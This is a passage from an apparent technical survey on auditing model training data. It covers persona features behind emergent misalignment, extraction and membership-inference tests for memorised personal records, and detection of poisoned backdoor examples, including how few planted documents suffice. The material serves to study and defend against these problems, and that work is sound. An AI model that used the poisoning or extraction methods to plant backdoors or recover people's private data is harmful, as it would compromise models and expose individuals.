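The strongest feature was active mainly on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Its rise perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment in tests. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal bad data before prompting does, although the researchers already knew which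 feature to watch.

An auditor without that knowledge might also lack test questions that reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data as input. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, where someone reading the labels might notice them.

The features that rise most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, worked with a single misaligned model and sampled good and bad answers to the same prompts. For each answer, they estimated a feature's contribution as

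−(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the activation. The contribution is large when the feature is unusually active and the answer depends on that feature. The researchers then subtracted the contribution to the good answer from the contribution to the bad one. The 100 features with the highest scores on this measure included more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 features whose activation had changed most.

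One feature, most active on heated political writing, produced both broad misalignment and excessive agreement with users' beliefs more strongly than any other. An auditor who traced it to training data would probably find a mix of examples behind the two behaviours.

Kowal and colleagues combined model comparison with attribution in a small test of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They fine-tuned a language model with 33 million weights to write hostile text after a trigger. Without using their knowledge of the trigger, they compared dictionaries from before and after fine-tuning and found features that the fine-tuning had created. Using these features, Concept Influence ranked the planted examples well above the others, with an area under the precision–recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. However, they had trained some of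 the dictionaries on the planted data, so an auditor would need that data both to find the features and to trace them.

### Looking for a persona's source on the web

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas, including harmful ones, during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens a harmful persona because a stronger one makes those answers more likely. If this is right, the fine-tuning examples explain why the persona became active but not where the model learned it. The explanation is plausible, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

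In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the earlier source. They fine-tuned one copy of each of four open language models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and a second copy on sound advice in the same field. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for those trained on sound advice.

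For each dictionary feature, they computed

Δ = average activation in the harmful copy − average activation in the sound copy

over the same type of test questions that Wang and colleagues had used. Comparing the two copies cancels changes that come only from the topic, such as more medical vocabulary. The researchers took the 200 features with the largest rises in each field. Most had nothing to do with harm, so they used the labels to choose 126 across the four models, including features for manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreaks.

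When used for steering, 25 of the 126 features could each make an aligned model misaligned while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent. The strongest, a feature in Gemma 3 27B for requests that the assistant become "evil", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. In the best cases, lowering certain features in the misaligned models cut the rate to 1–2%. Random features from the same top 200 almost never caused misalignment, so the labels had helped pick out the ones that did. How much a feature rose did not predict how well it would work for steering, which supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's objection.

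The researchers then sampled a million web pages, spread evenly across 24 topics, from Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation on each page. This method is similar to a vector filter, but uses a dictionary feature instead of a persona vector. The process took several days for each model, and about eight days for the largest.

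Some features were most active on pages about fictional villains, often from fan sites, or on texts about domination and coercion. Features for sarcasm were active on pages that shared a mocking tone but covered many topics, so a filter based on topic would miss most of these pages. The pages about coercion included first-person accounts of abuse, so a developer who deleted every high-ranking page would remove some victims' accounts from the training data.

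### Retraining on the pages

As a first check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each feature's top 1,000 pages. The feature rose in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight it was among the 200 features that rose most. But random web pages might also raise some of these features, because any web page differs greatly from an assistant's normal answers.

In a harder test, the researchers examined whether the pages could cause misalignment. They chose three features, each from a different model, and started with the top 50,000 pages for each feature. A language model removed poor pages, scored the rest for misalignment and wrote a user prompt to fit each page. The researchers built two datasets from the 1,000 best pairs of prompt and page. For one, GPT-4o-mini tidied up the human-written text but kept its content and tone. For the other, it wrote a new question and answer, using the page only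 as inspiration.

The tidied human text did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.58%, for Gemma 3, which also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Gentler training kept the answers coherent but produced hardly any misalignment.

The synthetic pairs worked better. With pairs based on the selected pages, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. With pairs based on random web pages, the misaligned rate was 3.96%, so most of the effect in Gemma 3 seems to come from the content of the selected pages. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference was smaller, 6.25% against 3.75%, so random pages produced more than half the effect. Across models and settings, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected pages (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

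Pairs based on pages chosen with Gemma 3's feature also worked on Gemma 2, which reached 10.83% after training on them. This makes the hidden transmission that Cloud and colleagues found an unlikely explanation, because it largely requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, and GPT-4o-mini wrote these pairs.

A language model also scored the pages for misalignment, so the experiment does not show that the features alone found the right pages. A search using only that model might have found equally effective pages. Vetter and colleagues also do not establish whether the synthetic pairs worked because of their question-and-answer format or because of language models' phrasing. Testing human-written pairs in the same format would help separate these explanations.

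Human-written text can also make a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that harmless human-written data made GPT-4o mildly misaligned after 5–10 training steps, although the model also became slightly incoherent. The human-written OASST1 conversations slightly raised Qwen2's evil score.

### Why the ranking does not reveal a feature's origin

Vetter and colleagues do not know what the four models were trained on, so they used Dolma 3 as a proxy. Dolma 3 and the models' real training data probably both come mostly from web crawls, so they are likely to contain similar material. But a model may never have seen the page that ranks first for one of its features.

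Having the real training data would solve only part of the problem. The ranking measures how strongly the trained model's feature responds to a page, not whether the page helped to create the feature. It would still produce a top 1,000 if every page in the corpus had been written after the model was trained. The pages that formed a feature might also rank low, for example if the model learned about manipulation from many novels that each contain only a few lines of it.

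Fine-tuning on the top pages shows that they can strengthen an existing feature, but not whether they created it. To find that out, a developer would have to remove the pages from the initial training data, train a new model and check whether a similar feature still formed. Vetter and colleagues did not have the resources to do this, and they describe their result as identifying the kind of content that may have shaped the features.

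Other experiments narrow down when in training a persona formed. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted four directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by running the same answers through it twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the four directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. The result suggests that fine-tuning relies on something already in the model, but Nadaf notes that it does not show where that something came from, because the model had already been trained as an assistant.

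*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that, in a related model with 32 billion weights, a persona direction was readable one stage earlier, before the model had learned to follow instructions. The source in that model must therefore lie in the initial training data, which contains far too much text for this finding to identify any particular document.

### Tracing one concept in an image

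An auditor of an image generator also needs to isolate a concept, such as the passport in the earlier example of a passport on a wooden desk. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) traces only the part of the picture that the auditor names.

Their method compares the generator's noise estimates for two prompts. Let ε(x; c) be the estimate for a noisy image x and prompt c. The direction for the passport is

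ε(x; "a passport on a wooden desk") − ε(x; "a wooden desk")

The desk contributes to both estimates, so it largely cancels. The query gradient gives the weight change that would move the generator's estimate further in this direction. For each training image, a second gradient gives the weight change that would move the generator's picture closer to that image. Concept-TRAK reduces both gradients to fewer numbers, as TRAK does, then combines them with the influence formula. It also scales the gradients from each denoising step to the same magnitude so that no noise level dominates. The auditor can trace the passport in one generated picture or passports in general.

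Park and colleagues tested Concept-TRAK on an image generator trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, but no red triangles. When the generator drew a red triangle, two older methods returned only blue triangles, so they found the source of the shape but not of the colour. Of Concept-TRAK's top ten training images for the shape, 80% were triangles, and of its top ten for the colour, 90% were red. This test is a small-scale version of the combination problem with abuse images.

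The test counts any red image as correct, however, so a simple search by colour would score 100%. There is a more serious weakness in another test, in which Park and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion a new concept from a few example images, then searched for those images among 100,000 others. In a trial with 48 samples, Concept-TRAK put them in the top ten about 96% of the time, against 4% for TRAK. But they had trained only the vector for a new word and kept the generator's weights fixed, so the example images had no effect on those weights. The result shows that the method recognises images of the concept, but doesn't establish that it can tell which images shaped the generator.

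Using Concept-TRAK to look for abuse images would also raise the legal problem of generating them, because it has to run denoising steps with the concept in the prompt. It could be a useful way to choose which of CommonPool's images to inspect for passports.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, go down to parts of a training image, but for models that read images and answer in text. Such a model divides an image into small patches. The researchers trained a dictionary whose features cover both patches and words. For a feature with activation r at one patch, its share of a training example's influence is

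−r × ∂P/∂r

where P is the product of the query gradient, the inverse curvature and the training gradient. Adding up the shares over a region shows how much of the influence came through that part of the image. With a passport scan, an auditor could see whether it affected an answer mainly through the portrait or through the printed number.

When Yao and colleagues removed the 256 most influential features from one model, 38% of its answers to questions about pictures changed, compared with 8% when they removed the 256 most active features. This confirms that the influential features affect the answers, but the researchers have not yet checked the scores for training examples by retraining the model. Those scores also seem fragile. When the researchers removed the image from the query, the ranking of features stayed fairly similar (correlations of 0.54 to 0.80), but the ranking of training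 examples largely reversed (−0.56 to −0.80). Unrelated rankings would have a correlation near zero, so the reversal may be partly an artefact of the method.

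## Finding private content a model has memorised

A feature or probe for passports can show that the image generator represents passports as a kind of image, but not that it stores any real person's passport. A privacy audit has to test for particular records, and the established tests use the model's outputs. In an extraction test, the auditor tries to make the model reproduce the record. In membership inference, the auditor checks whether the model predicts the record better than it would have without training on it.

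### Extracting images

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues set the pattern for extraction tests on image generators. They expected Stable Diffusion to have memorised duplicated images far more often than others, so they used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among its 160 million training images. They then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total.

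Pictures made from the same caption normally differ, because each starts from different noise. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers treated them as a probable copy and compared them with the training image. For two images with d colour values each, scaled from 0 to 1, they measured the distance

√(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²/d)

and counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. They recovered 94 images by this measure, and 109 when they included copies they recognised by eye. Most (58%) were photographs of a recognisable person.

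Only about 1 caption in 3,200 led to a copy, even among the most duplicated images, and most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The researchers also tried the 10,000 images that were least like any others and recovered none. Google's larger generator, Imagen, memorised more, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images and 3 of 500 unusual images that each occurred only once. A model could therefore memorise a passport scan that occurs once in CommonPool, but an extraction test would probably not find it.

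Later methods need less computation or less prior knowledge. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) used several orders of magnitude fewer model runs and recovered images from newer systems, including some whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. The method in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) needs no captions. It partly covers an image in noise, has Stable Diffusion v1.4 remove the noise, and repeats this thousands of times. Some pictures kept coming back, such as a room with a yellow chair that lasted more than 2,000 cycles, and many of these were memorised. An auditor could use this method without knowing what to look for. But it mostly recovered stock photographs, watermarks and shop templates that appear on many websites, whereas private documents rarely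 do.

It is unclear how much current generators memorise. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.0 on 500 captions known to trigger copying in earlier versions. Only 39 produced images with a similarity score above 0.3, and researchers usually require 0.7 to call an image a copy. But the newer model may have memorised other images that these captions would not reveal. Medical generators can copy much more. *RELICT-NI*, a study of synthetic brain scans, visually inspected generated images and classed 90% of the head CT scans as replicas of training scans, compared with 10% of the blood vessel images.

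### Extracting text

The standard test of memorisation in language models is to take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 word for word. Models can sometimes reproduce much longer passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly complete books from one of the four commercial models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though most of their attempts across the four models recovered 10% of a book or less.

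Personal details are harder to verify because they are short and easy to invent. A model completing "please send an email to" will almost always produce something that looks like an address. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave 5,000 blank email headers to the language model GPT-J-6B. On average, its replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails it was trained on. The researchers could tell these from invented addresses only because they had the training data.

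*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) collected 3,333 email addresses and 4,503 phone numbers from the Pile, a public collection of training text. It then gave models the text that came before each one and checked whether they continued with the correct address or number. An auditor without the training data would have to guess the preceding text.

Whether a model outputs a person's details can also depend on other people's data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) compares email addresses that share a first name. A simple classifier could use the addresses' surnames, domains and overlap with later training text to predict which ones a model would output, with 94% precision and 87% recall. A model that passes an extraction test might therefore fail it after further training, even if that training doesn't include the person's record again.

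Models may be especially likely to memorise unusual records. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a small model trained on data without duplicates memorised texts with rare words most. It could reproduce one sequence of Japanese words from a single token. The researchers had deliberately trained this model beyond its capacity, so the result may not apply to large models. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) measures leakage rates for email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, and warns against applying them to government identifiers, financial details or health data.

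### Membership inference with reference models

Membership in the training data can be sensitive even if the model never reproduces the record. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used hospital discharge records as one of their test cases. Learning that someone's record is in that dataset reveals that they were a patient.

The simplest test computes the model's loss on the record and reports "member" if the loss is low. But a model also has a low loss on anything easy to predict, such as a blank form. The likelihood-ratio test, known as LiRA, corrects for this with reference models, which the auditor trains in the same way as the audited model but on random subsets of similar data. Some of these subsets contain the record and others do not. The auditor fits a normal distribution to each group's losses on the record and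 computes

Λ = p(ℓ | trained with the record) / p(ℓ | trained without it)

where ℓ is the audited model's loss. Suppose the reference models trained with a passport have an average loss of 2.9 on it, the others average 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the audited model's loss is 2.85, Λ is about 2.7, which is weak evidence of membership. If the models trained with the passport averaged 2.5 and the audited model's loss were also 2.5, Λ would be about 270,000.

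LiRA works well on small image generators. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 of them on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. LiRA identified more than 70% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Duplicates were the hardest images to detect, because a second copy may be in the training data even when the first is not. Duplication makes a record easier to extract, but it can also make it harder to tell whether a particular copy was used in training.

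The results for language models are much weaker. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. When models were trained once on each example, with an amount of data suited to their size, as in typical large training runs, the AUROC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model. The test worked better when training was less typical. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUROC was 0.753 after one pass over an unusually small dataset and 0.797 after ten passes over a full-sized one.

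In the same study, 713 of the 1,000 examples with the highest scores were training examples, but the researchers could not feasibly extract any of them. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model may therefore have been trained on a record even if an auditor cannot extract it.

In a cleaner experiment, described in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last main training stage of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens, with some of the text replaced. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. As the reference, they used the developer's own model, which was trained on otherwise identical data in the same order.

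For documents that the model saw only once, comparison with this reference gave an AUROC of 0.767, but it identified only 3.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Without a reference model, the best AUROC was 0.566. An outside auditor would never have such a perfect reference, but a reference model that the developer had trained on the same data in a different order did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.745.

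Some records were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. In a smaller test on scientific papers, repetition raised detection from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight.

Detecting that a developer used a collection is far easier than detecting that it used a single record. With the near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the collection's use at the usual 5% significance level. With the last public version of the model before that training stage as the reference, the auditor would need 87 pairs. A regulator could use this test to check whether a developer trained on a hospital's records, if the hospital also had similar records that the developer could not have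 obtained. The test would not establish whether any one patient's record was included.

### Why a membership score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference tests cannot provide convincing evidence that a commercial model was trained on a particular record. The auditor has to know how often the test would flag that record if the developer had not used it. Measuring this rate would require training the model many times without the record. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and could rarely afford the training.

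Auditors usually measure the rate on other records instead, such as articles published after the model's training data was collected. These differ from older articles in topic and style, so a model may predict them less well for reasons unrelated to whether it was trained on them. Passports issued after the developer collected its images could be a poor comparison for the same reason if the country had changed the design. Using records from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference but limits the test to a short period, and the developer may have collected that source well before the cutoff.

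Another option is to compare a published text with drafts the author never released. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. A model never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than another name J. K. Rowling might have chosen, because it would have learned the name from reviews and fan pages.

Experiments support the concern about false positives. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag records that closely resemble a training record but were not in the training data. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training a model on some scientific papers also made it better at predicting papers it had never seen. The unseen papers' log-likelihood rose by an average of 0.042 per token, while being in the training data added only about 0.023.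 An auditor who looked only for a rise would have flagged many papers that the developer had not used.

The argument seems right for a claim that a model was trained on one particular existing record. It also applies to scores computed from a model's internals, such as the attention signals in *AttenMIA* (2026) or the feature drift in *G-Drift MIA* (2026), because a more sensitive score would still need a valid estimate of its false-positive rate. An auditor can still use membership scores to choose which records to investigate.

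### Planting canaries

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting canaries, which are records made for the test. The owner draws one at random from a set X of equally plausible alternatives and publishes only that one. After training, the auditor computes the model's loss on every alternative and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the canary, its ranking cannot depend on which alternative the owner happened to draw. Only k alternatives can be in the first k places, so

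false-positive rate ≤ k/|X|

Suppose a data protection authority makes 1,000 versions of an invented passport that differ only in a random nine-digit number, and posts one of them online. It later measures a model's loss on every version. If it accuses the developer of training on the posted version only when that version has one of the ten lowest losses, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. The authority doesn't need a reference model or any knowledge of the other training data.

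The proof requires a truly random draw, and the published canary must not influence other pages in the training data. The proof limits only false accusations, so the test can still miss a model that trained on the canary. A model may train on a canary once and still give it an ordinary rank, as Banaei and colleagues' low detection rate suggests. Planting several canaries makes such training easier to detect. If the authority plants 20 independently, a model that did not train on them would rank 17 or more in the better half of their alternatives only about 0.13% of the time.

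Canaries have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so they cannot help someone whose passport is already in CommonPool. A randomly issued document number may sometimes serve as a substitute, because the auditor could compare the model's loss on the real number with its loss on other possible numbers. This test would fail if the numbers follow a pattern, and it would show only that the model was trained on the number, not on a particular scan. Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction of a long, unpredictable passage as proof that a model was trained on it, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance.

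### Whether a few neurons store an image

Access to a model's internals might let an auditor find where the model stores a record. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) looked for individual neurons (single entries of an activation) responsible for copying in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 captions already known to trigger it.

For each caption, the method finds neurons in the layers that process the prompt whose activity is far outside its normal range. It switches them off until the copying stops, then switches them back on one at a time and selects only those whose reactivation brings the copying back. For images that the generator copied exactly, the method selected a median of four neurons, and for 28 captions a single neuron was enough. Switching off the selected neurons cut the similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same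 number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80.

This is a strong result with a good baseline, but the neurons did not each correspond to one record. Two of them, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the exactly copied images. The researchers noted that these neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out.

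Several of the same researchers later challenged the idea that memorisation is local. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) removed the neurons that NeMo had identified. The original captions then reproduced only 20% of the memorised images, but the researchers recovered 99% of them by searching for other inputs. The same search almost never reproduced images that the model had not memorised, so the search was not creating the images itself.

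The inputs that brought back one image were scattered widely, and their activations differed about as much as those for captions of different memorised images. The weights the method selected also varied from input to input. Fine-tuning the whole model worked much better, reducing the recovery rate to 2%. The neurons therefore seem to connect a caption to a stored image, and removing them leaves the image in the model. An auditor checking whether a developer has removed someone's photograph should not rely on the original caption alone.

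NeMo cannot search for unknown records because it needs a caption that triggers copying, but part of its method could help an auditor screen captions. For memorised images, the difference between the model's first noise estimate and the starting noise varies unusually little from one random start to another. The auditor could run one denoising step from several random starts for each caption of CommonPool's passport scans, then generate full pictures only for the captions where this difference is unusually consistent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, found an attention pattern that marks which regions of a generated picture are copied. This pattern might show that the portrait in a generated passport came from a training image while the printed details were new.

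### Dictionary features for personal data

There is little direct evidence that dictionary features can find memorised personal records. Studies so far have mostly tried to suppress personal data. *PrivacyScalpel* (2025), for example, looked for features that seemed to encode personal details and changed them to reduce leaks. Such studies usually count an intervention as successful if it makes the model less likely to output the real details.

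Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested whether that measure is sound. They fine-tuned three language models with 8 or 9 billion weights on invented medical notes, each ending with a name, patient number, phone number and email address. They trained dictionaries on three layers of each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of detail. For each combination, they chose the feature that most reduced the probability of the real details when they changed the activation h to

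h′ = h − 2zd

where z is the feature's value and d its direction. For comparison, they made changes of the same size in random directions.

By the usual measure, 17 of the 36 features worked. Lee and colleagues then added two requirements. The real details had to fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the feature had to have at least five times the effect of a random direction on both measures. Only one feature passed, for names in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, random directions suppressed every type of detail more than the chosen features did. In three of the nine layers, the procedure chose the same feature for all four types of detail.

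A second experiment tested 150 features, chosen by how often they were active just before the personal detail. Of these, 146 had about the same effect as a random direction. This may be partly because the models had hardly memorised the phone and patient numbers, which left little for a feature to influence. But the models had clearly memorised the email addresses, and no feature beat the random directions on those.

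Even the one successful feature represented names in general. It could not have represented a particular patient, because Lee and colleagues had trained the dictionaries on notes about other invented people. The probes that Goodfire trained for Rakuten have the same limitation. Features and probes can help sort candidate records, but an auditor still has to test each record.

### What someone asking about their own data would need

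Suppose a person asks the developer whether it used their passport to train the generator. The method that could be used to find out depends on how often the passport appears in the training data and who has access to that data.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Personal records it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the data | The training data and the person's details | Any recognisable copy, even if it occurs once |
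| Extraction | The model's outputs, and usually the caption or preceding text | Mostly records with many copies |
| Membership inference | The model's loss on the record and a close reference model | Some repeated or short records; collections more reliably |
| Canaries | The model's loss on the canary and its alternatives | Only records planted in advance |
| Memorisation neurons | The weights and a caption that triggers copying | Images the auditor already knows are memorised |
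| Features and probes | Activations | Kinds of personal data, not particular people's |

Searching the data is by far the best first step. The developer can look for the person's name and document number in captions and recognised text, and compare the passport scan's embedding with those of the training images. This can find a passport that appeared once in training and that the model barely learned from. As in the CommonPool audit, the search can miss illegible scans and images whose links have died. To avoid the problem of dead links, the developer should search the copy it used for training.

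If the developer refuses to search, membership inference is a poor substitute. Suppose 1,000 people ask about their records, 100 of them are in the data once each, and the test performs as well as Banaei and colleagues' did with a single threshold. It would correctly identify about four of the 100, miss the other 96, and wrongly flag nine people whose records were not in the data.

If the search finds a match, the auditor can test for memorisation by generating pictures from the matching image's caption and comparing them with the passport scan. If the person also wants the passport removed from the existing generator, the developer would have to retrain or extensively fine-tune it, then run extraction tests with many different inputs.

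## Finding poisoned training examples

An attacker who plants training examples to give a model a flaw tries to make them easy to overlook. The flaw is usually a backdoor, which ordinary tests of the model's outputs can reveal only if they happen to include its trigger. An auditor may have to look for these examples without knowing the trigger, what it does, or whether anyone attacked the data.

### Why reading the data is not enough

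Poisoned examples can work even when they are extremely rare. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data to make it write gibberish after a trigger phrase. 250 documents worked at every size, even though larger models trained on more clean text, while 100 were too few at any size. In the largest model's data, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

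The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The trigger probably explains why this result differs from those on adapters and fine-tuned models, where traces of a topic faded as its share of the data fell. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so clean training rarely changes the model's response to it. A general shift in the model's activations, by contrast, affects every input, so each clean example pushes against it.

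Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for still larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor.

Even so, sampling is a poor way to look for so few documents. A random 0.1% sample, like the one Hong and colleagues took from CommonPool, would miss all 250 about 78% of the time.

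An auditor might not recognise a poisoned example even after finding it. A trigger can be an ordinary sentence or a style of writing. The insecure code that caused emergent misalignment looked like routine programming help, and the data that covertly transmitted traits between models contained only numbers.

Auditors who screen text automatically mostly use text filters and language model judges. A filter flags odd words, repeated phrases or unreadable passages. A judge grades each example and can recognise harmful advice however it is worded. Judges can be very good at this, and in Rosser and Lee's test with harmful financial advice, the judge beat the gradient method. But both tools assess only what an example contains, so they may miss harm that comes from its effect on the model.

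### Activation clustering

Most detectors build on the 2018 idea that a model processes poisoned examples differently from clean ones even when it gives them the same label. For example, an attacker might put a small mark on pictures of planes and label them "bird". A classifier trained on this data recognises real birds by their wings and beaks, but it calls the planes birds because of the mark. The two groups should therefore produce different activations.

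Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by label, and compress each activation to about ten numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the clusters stop changing.
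5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data. The most reliable check was to retrain the classifier without one cluster and then use it to label the examples in that cluster. The retrained classifier will mostly label the marked planes as planes, even though the training data labelled them "bird", but it will still label real birds correctly.

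On handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the model's activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same clustering on raw pixels. The method also found all the poisoned film reviews in a text dataset, but each one ended with the same made-up signature, which a simple word count would probably have revealed.

### Spectral signatures

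Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clusters with a score for each example. They also start by training a classifier on the suspect data and grouping its activations by label. Within each label, they subtract the average activation h̄ and find the top singular direction v, along which the activations vary most. The score of example i is

τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄)·v)²

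They remove the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as they think the attacker could have planted, and retrain from scratch.

Suppose five images have the label "bird" and one of them is poisoned. Their average activation is (10, 10), and v is (0.6, 0.8).

| Image | Activation | Minus the average | Position along v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3, 9) | (−7, −1) | −5 | 25 |
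| Clean | (11, 3) | (1, −7) | −5 | 25 |
| Clean | (4, 2) | (−6, −8) | −10 | 100 |
| Clean | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned | (22, 26) | (12, 16) | 20 | 400 |

The poisoned image has by far the highest score, and it also determines v. Without it, the four clean images would spread equally in every direction, so there would be no top direction.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, and ordinary variation across them can hide a shift along one direction that would be easy to see if each image had only two. When Tran and colleagues scored images by the overall length of their activations, the scores of poisoned and clean images overlapped substantially.

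They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In their main results, the backdoor made the classifier mislabel 74–99.9% of test images containing the trigger. After they removed the suspected images and retrained the classifier, the rate was within one percentage point of a clean model's. In the worst case, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, too few to restore the backdoor.

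Tran and colleagues also proved that the method is guaranteed to work if the averages of the clean and poisoned examples are at least √(6/ε) × σ apart, where ε is the share of examples that are poisoned and neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. At 10% poison, that is about 8σ. At the 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' largest model, it is about 1,900σ. The method can succeed with less separation than this, but rare poison is harder to find because a few examples have little effect on which direction varies most.

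### What later work showed

These two methods are now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still adapt them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, revisits spectral signatures for models that process code.

The first clear failure came within a year, when *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on less conspicuous poison. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The researchers told the method which category to search and let it flag 135 images. In most trials it found no poisoned images, whereas flagging 135 at random would have found about 17. The poisoned images' activations barely differed from those of clean images in the same category.

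Activation clustering has a similar weakness. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers can leave poisoned and clean examples poorly separated. One way to decide whether a class contains poison is to measure how cleanly its two clusters separate, but *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many clean sets of images separated better than sets containing backdoor examples.

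Language models pose a further problem because both methods search among examples that share a label. The text used to train a chatbot has no labels, and an attacker may want to teach it a whole style of behaviour. More recent methods therefore mostly use gradients, which also reflect the answer that each example teaches.

### Tracing an observed failure

If someone has seen the model misbehave, the auditor can start from that output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) presents representation gradient tracing, which describes the failure with two vectors from one layer. The first is the activation h at the last token of the prompt, which reflects how the model represents the request. The second is the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which shows how that activation would have to change to make the answer more likely. The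 method joins h and g into one vector, does the same for every training example, and ranks the examples by cosine similarity to the failure.

Influence functions use gradients with respect to the weights, which may number in the billions. The vectors here have only a few thousand entries, so the auditor can store one for every example.

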